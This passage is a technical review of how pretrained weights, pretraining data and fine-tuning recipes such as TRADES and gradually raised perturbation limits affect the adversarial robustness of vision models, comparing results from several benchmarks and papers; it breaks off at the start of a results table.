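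Their ViT-B result from random weights also looks low. Rebuffi and colleagues' ViT-B reached 53.5% after equally long training with one fewer attack step. The Swin-S experiments show how much the training recipe matters. Adding RandAugment and then MixUp raised robust accuracy by 6.2 points, from 48.7% to 54.9%, which is nearly as large as the CLIP model's deficit. The CLIP experiment is a reason not to put CLIP weights into a recipe designed for another model, but it is much weaker evidence about image-text pretraining itself.

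### More data without adversarial training

More clean data does seem to help with other kinds of robustness. Liu and colleagues also tested models that had not been adversarially trained on ten ImageNet test sets, seven of which contain difficult changes such as unusual viewpoints, blur, sketches and artistic styles. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ViT-B's average score from 35.8 to 51.9 and Swin-B's from 46.7 to 53.3. After adversarial training, however, Swin-B showed no measurable gain from the ImageNet-21K weights against PGD or AutoAttack.

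Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied the effect of data on 36 models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks changed colours, laid geometric patterns over the image, inserted objects, or used corrupted and artistic versions. None used the model's gradients or kept the perturbation within a small ε. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack. For a dataset of n images, the average success rate in percent followed the line

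$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} n$$

By this fit, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by 3.2 points. But models with more data also tend to be larger, and the correlation between the two in this sample is 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues included the number of parameters p, most of the effect of data disappeared:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} n - 12.53\,\log_{10} p$$

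Moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K gives a predicted improvement of 3.4 points under the first formula and 0.5 points under the second. Moving from a ViT-B to a ViT-L gives a predicted improvement of about 7 points. Comparing a small model pretrained on ImageNet-1K with a large one pretrained on web images would therefore mostly measure the effect of model size, at least for these attacks.

Data quality may also matter. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two image-text models trained on about 155 times as much data came close, but most of the CLIP models did worse than expected from the size of their datasets. Average attack success rates were 27.9% for image-text models, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised models. The models in these groups also differ in size and training data, and Zimmerli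 and colleagues conclude that the training objective has little effect.

These results don't transfer directly to adversarial fine-tuning. The 36 models had no adversarial training, and a model can classify sketches and oddly coloured images well but still fail under PGD. The study does show that pretraining on more images can improve robustness in a broad sense, which makes the flat results under AutoAttack more surprising.

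### AdvXL and web-scale adversarial training

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial attacks during large-scale pretraining itself. Its method, AdvXL, trains the image model from random weights, first in a long stage on small images with a one- or two-step attack, then in a short stage on full-size images with three-step PGD. A ViT with 14-pixel patches processes 36 patches for an 84-by-84-pixel image, compared with 256 for a full-size image, so most of the training takes relatively little compute per image.

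Web images have captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues therefore use a text encoder g from an earlier CLIP-style model, keep its weights fixed, and train the image encoder f to match images with their captions t while under attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, g(t)\big)$$

The attack perturbs only the image, aiming to disrupt the match as much as possible. The objective is therefore close to CLIP's, but the image encoder has no clean training stage.

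AdvXL's largest model was a ViT-g with about one billion parameters, trained on ImageNet-1K and DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, which was a record in January 2024. The previous best AutoAttack accuracy was 59.6%, from Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. AdvXL used about 15 times as much compute as that model.

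It is unclear whether that Swin-L started from pretrained weights. Wang and colleagues list it as trained without them, but Liu and colleagues say that ImageNet-21K weights let them reach top robustness with a larger model and moderate compute. The ViT-g's image encoder did not start from a standard checkpoint.

Data is only one reason for the 11.4-point gain, because model size and training length increased too. Smaller runs partly separate these factors. The next table gives the number of training samples in the low-resolution stage (counting repeats), clean accuracy, and accuracy under 20-step PGD.

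| Model | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Samples | Clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 75.0 / 55.0 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8 / 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 / 58.3 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M, captioned web images | 2.56 billion | 80.5 / 62.2 |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 76.7 / 54.8 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 / 60.5 |
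| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 / 68.2 |

The first two rows differ only in the data. Adding ImageNet-21K raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points at the same training length, although the model saw each image far less often. Tripling the training length added another 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues had seen diminishing returns from longer training on ImageNet-1K alone, so a larger dataset is valuable partly because it makes a long adversarial run worthwhile.

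Pretraining on attacked ImageNet-21K images added 1.1 points in one study, while clean pretraining on ImageNet-21K added roughly nothing in another. The difference is small, and the studies used different models and recipes. Wang and colleagues found that varying the first-stage attack from one to three steps had almost no effect on a ViT-B's final robustness, but they did not test a first stage with no attack. That comparison would show how much of AdvXL's advantage depends on attacking the large dataset and how much clean pretraining on the same images would provide.

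### Why extra clean images may not help

Singh and colleagues believe that pretrained weights help mainly by getting adversarial training past its difficult early stage. If so, ImageNet-1K weights may already be good enough, and better weights would speed up early training without changing the final robust accuracy. The ImageNet-21K run in ARES-Bench fits this explanation, since its robust accuracy rose quickly but ended level with that of the run from random weights.

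The model may also forget what it learned from the extra images. In the same run, clean accuracy fell and then only partly recovered, which Liu and colleagues describe as catastrophic forgetting. Adversarial training on ImageNet-1K trains the model only to distinguish 1,000 classes under attack. Nothing in the loss preserves features for the other 20,000 or so classes in ImageNet-21K, and each epoch updates the model on another 1.28 million attacked images.

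Some of the extra knowledge may be easy for an attacker to exploit. Separating closely related classes often depends on fine detail, and adversarial training makes models rely on it less. Liu and colleagues measured this reliance by blurring away high frequencies and finding how much of the frequency range a model needed to classify an image correctly. On their scale, adversarial training lowered the average from 28.1 to 21.6 for Swin-B and from 28.5 to 21.3 for ViT-B. They did not measure whether ImageNet-21K pretraining adds mostly high-frequency features. Before adversarial training, this pretraining made Swin models less robust under AutoAttack and ViTs more robust, so a single explanation may not fit both architectures.

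Finally, the models in the clean ImageNet-21K comparisons had at most 88 million parameters and may have been too small to benefit. In AdvXL, the ViT-H was no more robust than the smaller ViT-L when both trained on ImageNet-1K alone, but it was 2.2 points more robust when both also used ImageNet-21K and a longer schedule. Clean pretraining on ImageNet-21K could likewise help only models several times larger than a ViT-B.

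## Forty pretrained models on six small datasets

A long run of adversarial training on ImageNet can make up for poor starting weights because it has 1.28 million images to learn from, but most people who fine-tune a model have far fewer. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (August 2025) tested 40 checkpoints on six datasets with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images each. The best model was a ConvNeXt-B with supervised ImageNet-22K pretraining, which averaged 66.0% accuracy over clean, attacked and corrupted images. The same architecture with CLIP weights averaged 64.7%. For ViT-B, the best pretraining depended on the loss. A CLIP checkpoint with further supervised training did best under TRADES and worst under classic adversarial training.

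### Datasets, attacks and tuning

Five of the datasets contain ordinary photographs, and Land Use contains aerial images.

| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 1,020 | 102 | 10 |
| UC Merced Land Use | 1,428 | 21 | 68 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,128 | 37 | 85 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 3,334 | 100 | 33 |
| Caltech101 | 5,899 | 101 | 58 |
| Stanford Cars | 6,922 | 196 | 35 |

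Every checkpoint gets a new classification head and trains on each dataset twice, once with classic adversarial training and once with TRADES. Both losses use ten-step APGD at ε = 4/255. The benchmark also includes two protocols that need less compute (full fine-tuning for five epochs, and training only a linear head), and robust checkpoints did best in both. All results below come from full fine-tuning for 50 epochs.

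The benchmark then measures accuracy under five conditions:

- clean images
- ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 4/255, the kind used in training
- ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 2
- ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes to 75
- common corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at strength 3 on a scale of 5

The paper uses AutoAttack, but its description suggests that it applies only one of the four attack methods to each test image, in rotation. If so, the robust accuracies are higher than the full set of attacks would give and are not comparable with the ImageNet results of Singh and colleagues.

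The benchmark fixes β at 1 for TRADES. Classic adversarial training has no equivalent setting, so tuning β would have given TRADES an extra chance to do well. A value of 1 puts fairly little weight on robustness; Jiang and colleagues, for example, used 6.

An automatic search chose the learning rate and weight decay, separately for the backbone and the head, and decided whether to lower the learning rate gradually during training. Each configuration got 140 minutes of search on one GPU. The search could therefore try more settings for small networks than for large ones, which the paper defends as closer to what practitioners face. It kept the settings with the lowest loss on a quarter of the validation images, which is only 63 images for Land Use.

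The learning rate matters especially here because each run has so few weight updates. Each update uses a batch of 1,042 images, more than the whole Flowers training set, so a 50-epoch run has 50 updates on Flowers and about 350 on Stanford Cars. At the same batch size, one epoch on ImageNet would have more than 1,200.

### Borda and sum scores

Six datasets and five test conditions give 30 accuracies for each combination of checkpoint and loss. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* combines them in two ways. Let a_v(i) be the accuracy of combination i in case v, and let rank_v(i) be its place among all 80 combinations in that case. The Borda score B and the sum score S are

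$$B(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{30}\big(m_v-\mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big),\qquad S(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{30}a_v(i)$$

where m_v is the number of different ranks, which is 80 if there are no ties. In each case, first place earns 79 points and last place earns none, so the highest possible Borda score is 2,370. The winning ConvNeXt-B scored 2,281, which means it came about fourth on average.

Under the Borda score, a model gets the same extra point whether it beats the next one by 0.1 percentage points or by 20. The sum score reflects the size of the lead, and dividing it by 30 gives the mean accuracy, so the winner's sum of 19.79 is a mean of 66.0%. The ConvNeXt-B with CLIP weights came fourth by Borda score but second by sum. The comparisons below use mean accuracies because they are easier to interpret.

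A mean over these five conditions can hide the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Suppose one model scores 90% on clean images, 80% on corrupted ones, and 20%, 30% and 10% under the three attacks. Another scores 60%, 55%, 40%, 45% and 30%, in the same order. Both average 46%, although the second is twice as accurate under the ℓ∞ attack (40% versus 20%). The published rankings do not list the conditions separately.

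Models that did well under one condition mostly did well under the others. Across all 80 combinations, the average rank correlation between two conditions was 0.80, though it was only 0.68 on the Pet dataset. Clean accuracy correlated most strongly with accuracy on corrupted images and least strongly with accuracy under ℓ1 attacks.

### ViT-B under two losses

Seven standard checkpoints in the benchmark share the ViT-B architecture. The table gives their mean accuracies in percent, calculated from the published sum scores.

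| Pretraining | TRADES | Classic |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, then ImageNet-1K labels | 50.8 | 19.4 |
| CLIP | 42.8 | 28.5 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1K | 41.7 | 37.7 |
| MAE | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22K | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22K then 1K | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| DINO | 17.8 | 22.1 |

The rankings under classic adversarial training and TRADES are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.04. Most of the disagreement comes from the CLIP checkpoints. Switching to TRADES raised mean accuracy by 14 points for plain CLIP and by 31 points for CLIP with further supervised training. None of the other five changed by more than 4.4 points.

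TRADES may help because its first updates are almost ordinary fine-tuning. A new head typically gives every class about the same probability, whether or not the image has been attacked. The TRADES penalty for changed predictions therefore starts close to zero, while the clean cross-entropy starts at about log 102, or 4.6, on Flowers. The penalty grows only once the model makes confident predictions that an attack can change. Classic adversarial training has no clean term, so it adapts the features to attacked images from the first update. CLIP's low scores under this loss are consistent with Ngnawé and colleagues' finding that standard checkpoints transfer poorly when trained at a fixed ε.

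The benchmark did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for all the results. MAE also starts with a new head but gained only 0.9 points from TRADES, and DINO lost 4.4. CoaT-Tiny, a small supervised network that combines convolution with attention, also had a large swing like CLIP's, averaging 52.8% with TRADES and 20.1% with classic training. Some of the low scores may come from individual runs that failed on one or more datasets.

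Three of the checkpoints were pretrained on the same ImageNet-1K images, so they give the fairest comparison of objectives. Supervised pretraining beat MAE by 5.3 points with TRADES and 2.2 with classic training, and DINO was far behind both. In Xu and colleagues' ViT-S experiment, where the target was ImageNet itself, MAE had beaten supervised weights. The order may have reversed because MAE's features need more tuning before they separate classes well, and the small datasets allow very little.

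DINO's result is so low that it probably reflects a failed recipe more than weak features. The model had not learned the tasks well even without attacks. Its TRADES mean across the five conditions is 17.8%, so even if its accuracy were zero under all three attacks, it would average only about 44.5% on clean and corrupted images.

### ConvNeXt-B under the same losses

The ConvNeXt-B results are higher and depend much less on the loss. LAION-2B, the source of captions for most of the CLIP checkpoints, contains about 2.3 billion image-text pairs from the web. LAION-Aesthetic is a subset that a model selected for visual appeal.

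| Pretraining | TRADES | Classic |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-22K | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 64.7 | 51.4 |
| CLIP, LAION-Aesthetic | 60.8 | 48.4 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22K then 1K | 56.7 | 50.4 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1K | 54.7 | 48.0 |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K and 1K labels | 48.8 | 32.5 |

TRADES gave better results for all six checkpoints, and the rank correlation between the columns is 0.94. Supervised ImageNet-22K weights did best under both losses, and CLIP on LAION-2B was less than two points behind.

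That gap is too small to rank the two. Land Use has 420 test images and the other datasets have 1,000 each, which gives each mean a standard error of up to 0.7 points. The benchmark also reports only one run per configuration, so the variation between repeated runs is unknown. CLIP's ten-point lead over supervised ImageNet-1K weights with TRADES is much harder to attribute to chance.

Architecture often mattered more than pretraining. When fine-tuned with TRADES, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 13 points starting from supervised ImageNet-1K weights, by 22 from CLIP weights and by 35 from supervised ImageNet-22K weights. The best model on each of the six datasets was also a convolutional network. On Caltech101 and Land Use, the best models exceeded 80% accuracy under all five conditions.

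Pretraining on attacked images gave no consistent advantage when fine-tuning lasted 50 epochs. With TRADES, a robust ConvNeXt-B averaged 55.4%, only 0.7 points more than its standard ImageNet-1K counterpart. A robust ViT-B did 10.7 points worse than the standard version, while a robust DeiT-S did 21 points better. A standard checkpoint is therefore not necessarily a worse choice when the budget allows all 50 epochs.

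### More labels before adversarial fine-tuning

Replacing ImageNet-1K weights with ImageNet-22K weights barely changed the robust accuracy of Singh and colleagues' models when the target task was ImageNet. On the small datasets, the same replacement changed the mean accuracy a great deal and sometimes lowered it.

| Architecture | Change with TRADES | Change with classic training |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | +11.2 | +5.3 |
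| ConvNeXt-T | −1.8 | −3.6 |
| ViT-B | −11.0 | −8.5 |
| ViT-S | −3.0 | +12.4 |

Only ConvNeXt-B gained under both losses. ViT-S gained a lot with classic training, but from a very low baseline. Its ImageNet-1K version averaged 9.1% and had the worst sum score of all 80 combinations.

The ImageNet-22K checkpoint of ViT-B was pretrained on 14 million labelled images, so its 11-point deficit on flowers, cars and aeroplanes more likely comes from fine-tuning than from worse features. The search may have found worse training settings for this checkpoint, or the checkpoint may be easier to damage in the first few updates. Repeating the runs with a longer search would help to tell these explanations apart.

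Some checkpoints were trained on both captions and labels. According to Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_clip_224.laion2b_ft_in1k*, the ViT-B version was trained first on LAION-2B image-text pairs and then on ImageNet-1K labels. The ConvNeXt-B version had two supervised stages, one on ImageNet-12K (a subset of ImageNet-22K with about 12,000 classes) and one on ImageNet-1K.

In this benchmark, further supervised training raised CLIP's mean accuracy in only one of four comparisons. With TRADES, accuracy rose 8.0 points for ViT-B but fell 15.9 for ConvNeXt-B. With classic training, it fell 9.1 points for ViT-B and 18.9 for ConvNeXt-B. A supervised stage might have been expected to repair the weakness that Liu and colleagues blamed on the missing text encoder, because it trains the image encoder to classify on its own.

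One possible explanation is that training on ImageNet labels discards knowledge that the small datasets need. CLIP's captions may distinguish car or aircraft models, while ImageNet-1K has broader classes for most vehicles. But this would not explain the ViT-B gain with TRADES. The two ConvNeXt-B checkpoints may also differ in their CLIP training, because the name of the one with supervised training indicates a recipe with extra augmentation and regularisation.

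### EVA-02 and its reconstruction targets

EVA-02-B was the strongest checkpoint from image-only self-supervision, averaging 58.7% with TRADES and 43.9% with classic training. It beat every standard ViT-B under both losses, and with TRADES it was 22 points ahead of MAE. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* places the two models in the same category because neither was pretrained directly on labels or captions, although they learn very different things.

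MAE reconstructs the pixels of hidden patches. EVA-02, as Fang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *EVA-02*, explain, reconstructs the features that another network computes for those patches. That network is the image encoder of EVA-CLIP, a model with one billion parameters that learned to match images with text. EVA-02 hides 40% of the patches and minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{EVA}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\cos\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(z_i),\,t_i\big)$$

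where M is the set of hidden patches, z_i is EVA-02's output for patch i, and t_i is EVA-CLIP's feature for the same patch. The normalisation and the linear layer W bring the output into the same form as the target. The loss is lowest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

EVA-02 learns to predict EVA-CLIP's features for hidden patches from the rest of the image. It sees no captions in this stage, but EVA-CLIP was itself trained on captions. EVA-02's result is therefore poor evidence for pixel reconstruction and somewhat better evidence for image-text training.

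*EVA* (2022), the paper on the preceding model, compared several targets in small pilot experiments. It found that reconstructing hidden CLIP features directly worked very well, and that there was no need to convert the features into codes from a fixed list first, as some other masked models do.

EVA-02 also differs from MAE in its data and architecture. The base model learned from ImageNet-21K images, without their labels, for 150 epochs, while MAE used only ImageNet-1K. Its Transformer blocks include several changes borrowed from language models, such as a different way of encoding each patch's position. Fang and colleagues found that, with the same EVA-CLIP targets and 300 epochs of pretraining, these architectural changes raised accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet from 84.0% to 85.6%. Longer pretraining on ImageNet-1K raised it to 86.8%, and switching to ImageNet-21K with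 the same number of updates raised it only slightly more, to 87.0%. Nobody has measured how much each change contributes after adversarial fine-tuning.

EVA-02's advantage did not extend to its smallest version. EVA-02-Ti, with 6 million parameters, averaged 27.9% with TRADES and 18.3% with classic training. DeiT-Ti, a ViT of about the same size with supervised ImageNet-1K pretraining, averaged 37.6% and 25.4%. A very small model may not be able to learn enough from EVA-02's large teacher, or EVA-02-Ti may have needed different fine-tuning settings.

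### The ranking under ordinary fine-tuning

A checkpoint's advantage in ordinary fine-tuning often disappears in adversarial fine-tuning. Goldblum, Souri and colleagues fine-tuned many of the same kinds of checkpoint without attacks in *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), and two of their datasets, Flowers and Aircraft, are also in the adversarial benchmark. The next table compares their clean accuracies for ViT-B with the mean accuracies after adversarial fine-tuning over all six datasets and five conditions.

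| ViT-B pretraining | Ordinary, Flowers | Ordinary, Aircraft | Adversarial, TRADES | Adversarial, classic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96.8 | 76.4 | 42.8 | 28.5 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-22K | 99.4 | 70.2 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| DINO | 97.2 | 71.8 | 17.8 | 22.1 |
| MAE | 94.6 | 72.3 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1K | 94.0 | 62.0 | 41.7 | 37.7 |

Supervised ImageNet-1K weights gave the lowest accuracy on both datasets in ordinary fine-tuning. After adversarial fine-tuning, they ranked second with TRADES and first with classic training. CLIP had the highest average accuracy in ordinary fine-tuning and ranked first with TRADES, but not with classic training. Average ordinary accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.1 with the TRADES column and −0.7 with the classic one. Five checkpoints are too few to estimate these correlations well, but the results don't support choosing a ViT-B by its ordinary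 accuracy.

The ranking of pretrained weights changed less for ConvNeXt-B after adversarial fine-tuning. ImageNet-22K weights beat ImageNet-1K weights by 4.7 points on both Flowers and Aircraft in ordinary fine-tuning, and they also led after adversarial fine-tuning with either loss. Part of the difference between the architectures may come from how easily each trains adversarially on so few images.

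The training recipes differed in ways that could favour some checkpoints. Goldblum and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with MixUp, CutMix and RandAugment, and tried the same small grid of learning rates and weight decays for each pretrained model. Their batches were about as large as those in the adversarial benchmark, so their runs on Flowers also had only about 100 updates. MAE still reached 94.6% on Flowers. Too few updates can therefore explain MAE's weaker position in the adversarial benchmark only if adversarial fine-tuning needs many more updates than standard fine-tuning.

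DINO also did poorly without attacks in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments. A DINO ViT-S reached 73.7% on Flowers and 48.2% on Aircraft, while a supervised ImageNet-1K ViT-S reached 96.2% and 61.7%. The larger DINO ViT-B did not show this problem. DINO checkpoints may be unusually sensitive to fine-tuning settings when data are scarce, and adding attacks could make this worse.

Robustness after ordinary training also did not predict which checkpoint would do well in adversarial fine-tuning. Goldblum and colleagues attacked ViT-B classifiers on ImageNet with 20-step PGD at ε = 1/255. DINO kept 53.6% accuracy, MAE 50.9% and CLIP 47.9%, while the supervised models kept 27.1% with ImageNet-1K pretraining and 23.0% with ImageNet-21K. But DINO ranked last among these five after adversarial fine-tuning with either loss.

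These PGD figures also conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who measured accuracies below 10% for both MAE and a supervised ViT-B at the same ε, with the supervised model ahead. Accuracies near 50% are implausibly high for models with no adversarial training, so the attack in *Battle of the Backbones* was probably less effective than expected from its settings.

### Is supervised pretraining best?

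*A Guide to Robust Generalization* concludes that supervised pretraining gives the best results when there is enough compute for full fine-tuning, and that image-text pretraining is also promising. The Borda scores support the first conclusion, since the top three models were all supervised. They were ConvNeXt-B and two versions of CoAtNet-2, a network that combines convolution with attention.

But supervised models had a better chance of winning, partly because most of the checkpoints are supervised. CoAtNet-2 and Swin-B also appear only with supervised weights, and Swin-B had the highest mean accuracy under classic training (55.9%). No ConvNeXt in the benchmark has MAE or DINO pretraining. Only ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B allow direct comparisons between supervised and self-supervised weights.

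Averages over the large models show no clear winner either. The mean Borda score was 1,615 for models with two supervised stages, 1,567 for CLIP models and 1,552 for models with one supervised stage. These groups also contain different architectures, so even a larger gap could not have been attributed to the pretraining objective alone.

Pretraining data also confounds the comparison. The winning ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which has 14 million labelled images. With ImageNet-1K labels alone, supervised ConvNeXt-B was well behind both CLIP versions, but CLIP pretraining used over a hundred times as many images as the winner's. The results support ImageNet-22K weights as a practical choice for this architecture, but they can't show that pretraining on labels produces more useful features than pretraining on captions.

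Goldblum and colleagues found a similar pattern without adversarial attacks and attributed the supervised lead mainly to larger pretraining datasets. They scored each model by how many standard deviations it was above the average for a task, then compared the three best models in each group. In classification, supervised ImageNet-21K models scored 0.94, compared with 0.57 for self-supervised models, including CLIP, and 0.53 for supervised models pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1K.

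The equal tuning budget may have favored some pretraining objectives over others. On ImageNet, the best learning rate that Goldblum and colleagues tried was 0.001 for MAE and 0.0001 for CLIP. They suspect that different pretraining methods produce weights of very different magnitudes, which need different learning rates. A search limited to 140 minutes can miss a good setting, and each trial of adversarial fine-tuning takes several times as long as one of ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the lowest scores could therefore improve considerably with more tuning.

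*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports that moving from medium to large models improved image-only self-supervised checkpoints by 80%, compared with 43% for supervised ones, but the 80% figure relies on mislabeled model sizes. The paper's list of checkpoints correctly labels the DINO ViT-B as large, but its ranking table labels it as medium, and the 80% figure can be reproduced from the Borda scores only by counting DINO as medium. The other model labeled medium in this group, EVA-02-Ti, has 6 million parameters, which puts it in the benchmark's small category. With both models labeled correctly, the benchmark has no medium-sized image-only self-supervised checkpoints, so it can't be used to measure how much these methods gain from moving from medium to large models.

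## CLIP against supervised weights when the perturbation is raised gradually

Whether CLIP or supervised weights work better as a starting point depends on how soon the training attacks reach full strength. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of checkpoint on five small datasets. With the perturbation limit ε fixed at 4/255 from the first epoch, supervised weights gave much higher clean and robust accuracy than CLIP weights, for both ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. When ε started at zero and rose gradually, CLIP had the higher mean robust accuracy with both architectures. It led by 16.5 points with ViT-B but by only 3.4 with ConvNeXt-B, where the lead came from two of the five datasets.

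### Six checkpoints and five datasets

Four of the six checkpoints are supervised. ViT-B and ResNet-50 were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, while Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B were pretrained on ImageNet-22K and then ImageNet-1K. The other two, a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B, were pretrained with CLIP on LAION-2B, a dataset of captioned web images. The experiments did not include MAE or DINO.

Four of the datasets require fine distinctions: CUB has 200 bird species, Stanford Dogs 120 breeds, Stanford Cars 196 car models and FGVC Aircraft 100 aircraft variants. Caltech256 has 257 classes of varied objects, which are easier to tell apart. Every model gets a new classification head, so CLIP's zero-shot classifier is not used. Classic adversarial training updates the whole network for 50 epochs with seven-step APGD, and the tests use ten-step APGD at ε = 4/255 or 8/255.

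Ngnawé and colleagues searched for a learning rate and weight decay for 30 minutes per configuration and kept the settings with the best clean accuracy. They searched only with ε fixed and reused those settings for the gradual runs. The gradual runs therefore had no extra tuning, but the settings may not be the best for them with either CLIP or supervised weights.

### Suboptimal transfer and the delay in learning

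Suboptimal transfer, the loss of clean accuracy relative to ordinary fine-tuning, depends more on the dataset than on the checkpoint. At a fixed ε of 4/255, the supervised Swin-B reached 97.2% clean accuracy on Imagenette, whose ten classes all come from ImageNet-1K, 80.0% on Caltech256, and only 7.7% on Aircraft.

The checkpoint also affects which datasets are hard. The supervised ViT-B ended with higher clean accuracy on Dogs (56.4%) than on CUB (42.8%), whereas Swin-B did better on CUB (72.3%) than on Dogs (61.9%). A dataset's difficulty under ordinary fine-tuning is therefore not enough to predict how much the attacks will lower accuracy.

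These models hardly learn the task at first, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. Ngnawé and colleagues define the start of learning as the epoch when clean validation accuracy passes 5%. At ε = 4/255, this happened around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger perturbations caused longer delays, and some models never passed 5% in 50 epochs.

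The length of the delay had a correlation above 0.9 with the severity of suboptimal transfer. A late start leaves fewer epochs for learning, and the learning rate is also lower by then because it follows a cosine curve that falls towards zero by the end of training. Ignoring the short warm-up, the rate is half its peak by epoch 25 and about a third by epoch 30. A model that starts learning on Aircraft after epoch 30 has less than 40% of the epochs left and can make only small updates in them.

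The correlation does not prove that the delay causes the low final accuracy. Strong early attacks could damage the pretrained features, which would both delay learning and limit final accuracy.

### A schedule with two hinges

To avoid the delay, Ngnawé and colleagues start with ordinary fine-tuning, then raise ε in a straight line and finish at full strength. For epoch t and target ε_g, the perturbation size is

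$$\varepsilon(t)=\varepsilon_g\times\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

The perturbation limit ε starts rising at epoch T₁ and reaches its target at epoch T₂. With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, epoch 20 is 8/25, or 32%, of the way up. For a target of 4/255, ε is then 1.28/255, so each pixel channel can change by just over one brightness level.

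Ngnawé and colleagues chose both hinges from the worst case in their early experiments, Swin-B on Aircraft. In ordinary fine-tuning, that model reached 90% of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11, so they put the first hinge at epoch 12. Under a fixed ε, learning began around epoch 37 on average, so they kept the attack below full strength until then. They used the same hinges for every checkpoint and dataset.

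Debenedetti and colleagues had already raised ε gradually over ten epochs when training from random weights, but this added only 0.7 points of robust accuracy. The gradual increase matters much more here, perhaps because a pretrained model starts with useful features that fine-tuning could destroy.

#### Changing the hinges

The table shows how the two hinges affected Swin-B on Cars, with a target of 4/255.

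| T₁ | T₂ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (fixed ε) | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| 0 | 12 | 67.7 | 40.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0 | 47.3 |
| 12 | 37 (standard) | 84.7 | 43.2 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 | 35.8 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3 | 24.8 |

A sudden jump in ε was worse than a strong attack from the start. With both hinges at epoch 12, the model first learned the task without attacks, but its accuracy collapsed when ε jumped to 4/255 and did not recover in the remaining 38 epochs. Lost training time alone therefore can't explain suboptimal transfer.

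Moving the hinges from their standard epochs to epochs 5 and 25 raised robust accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6. Ngnawé and colleagues did not repeat this test with a CLIP checkpoint, so the best hinges for CLIP may differ.

The order of the perturbation sizes matters too. The standard schedule, which raises ε gradually, averages about half the target over a whole run. In another experiment, Ngnawé and colleagues drew ε at random between zero and the target in each epoch, which gives the same average. With a target of 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B then reached only 8.1% clean accuracy on Cars, against 90.9% with the gradual schedule. Strong attacks early in training seem to cause the drop, even when milder epochs follow.

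The schedule also lowers the learning rate at which the model trains on the strongest attacks. By epoch 37, the cosine schedule has reduced the learning rate to about 16% of its peak, so training on full-strength attacks can change the weights only slowly. Part of the benefit could come from these smaller updates. Separating the two effects would require changing the learning-rate curve while keeping the same rise in ε.

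### Expected robustness

Clean and robust accuracy describe the two ends of a range, from no perturbation to the largest one allowed. Ngnawé and colleagues also average over everything in between. If Acc_ε is accuracy under an attack of size ε, expected robustness is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon$$

Expected robustness is the average height of the accuracy curve between zero perturbation and the target. It is computed by attacking the model at steps of 1/255 and joining the resulting accuracies with straight lines. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on clean images and 72%, 62%, 51% and 40% at ε = 1/255 to 4/255. The averages of neighbouring values are 76%, 67%, 56.5% and 45.5%, and their mean gives an expected robustness of 61.3%.

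Expected robustness suits a setting in which perturbations of every size up to the target are equally likely. Against a determined attacker, who would always use the largest perturbation allowed, robust accuracy at the target is the relevant figure. Expected robustness also adds little information in these experiments. At 4/255, each model's mean expected robustness is within two points of the midpoint between its mean clean and robust accuracies.

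### The reversal at 4/255

The next table averages the results over the five datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and expected robustness, in percent.

| Checkpoint | ε fixed at 4/255 | ε raised gradually to 4/255 |
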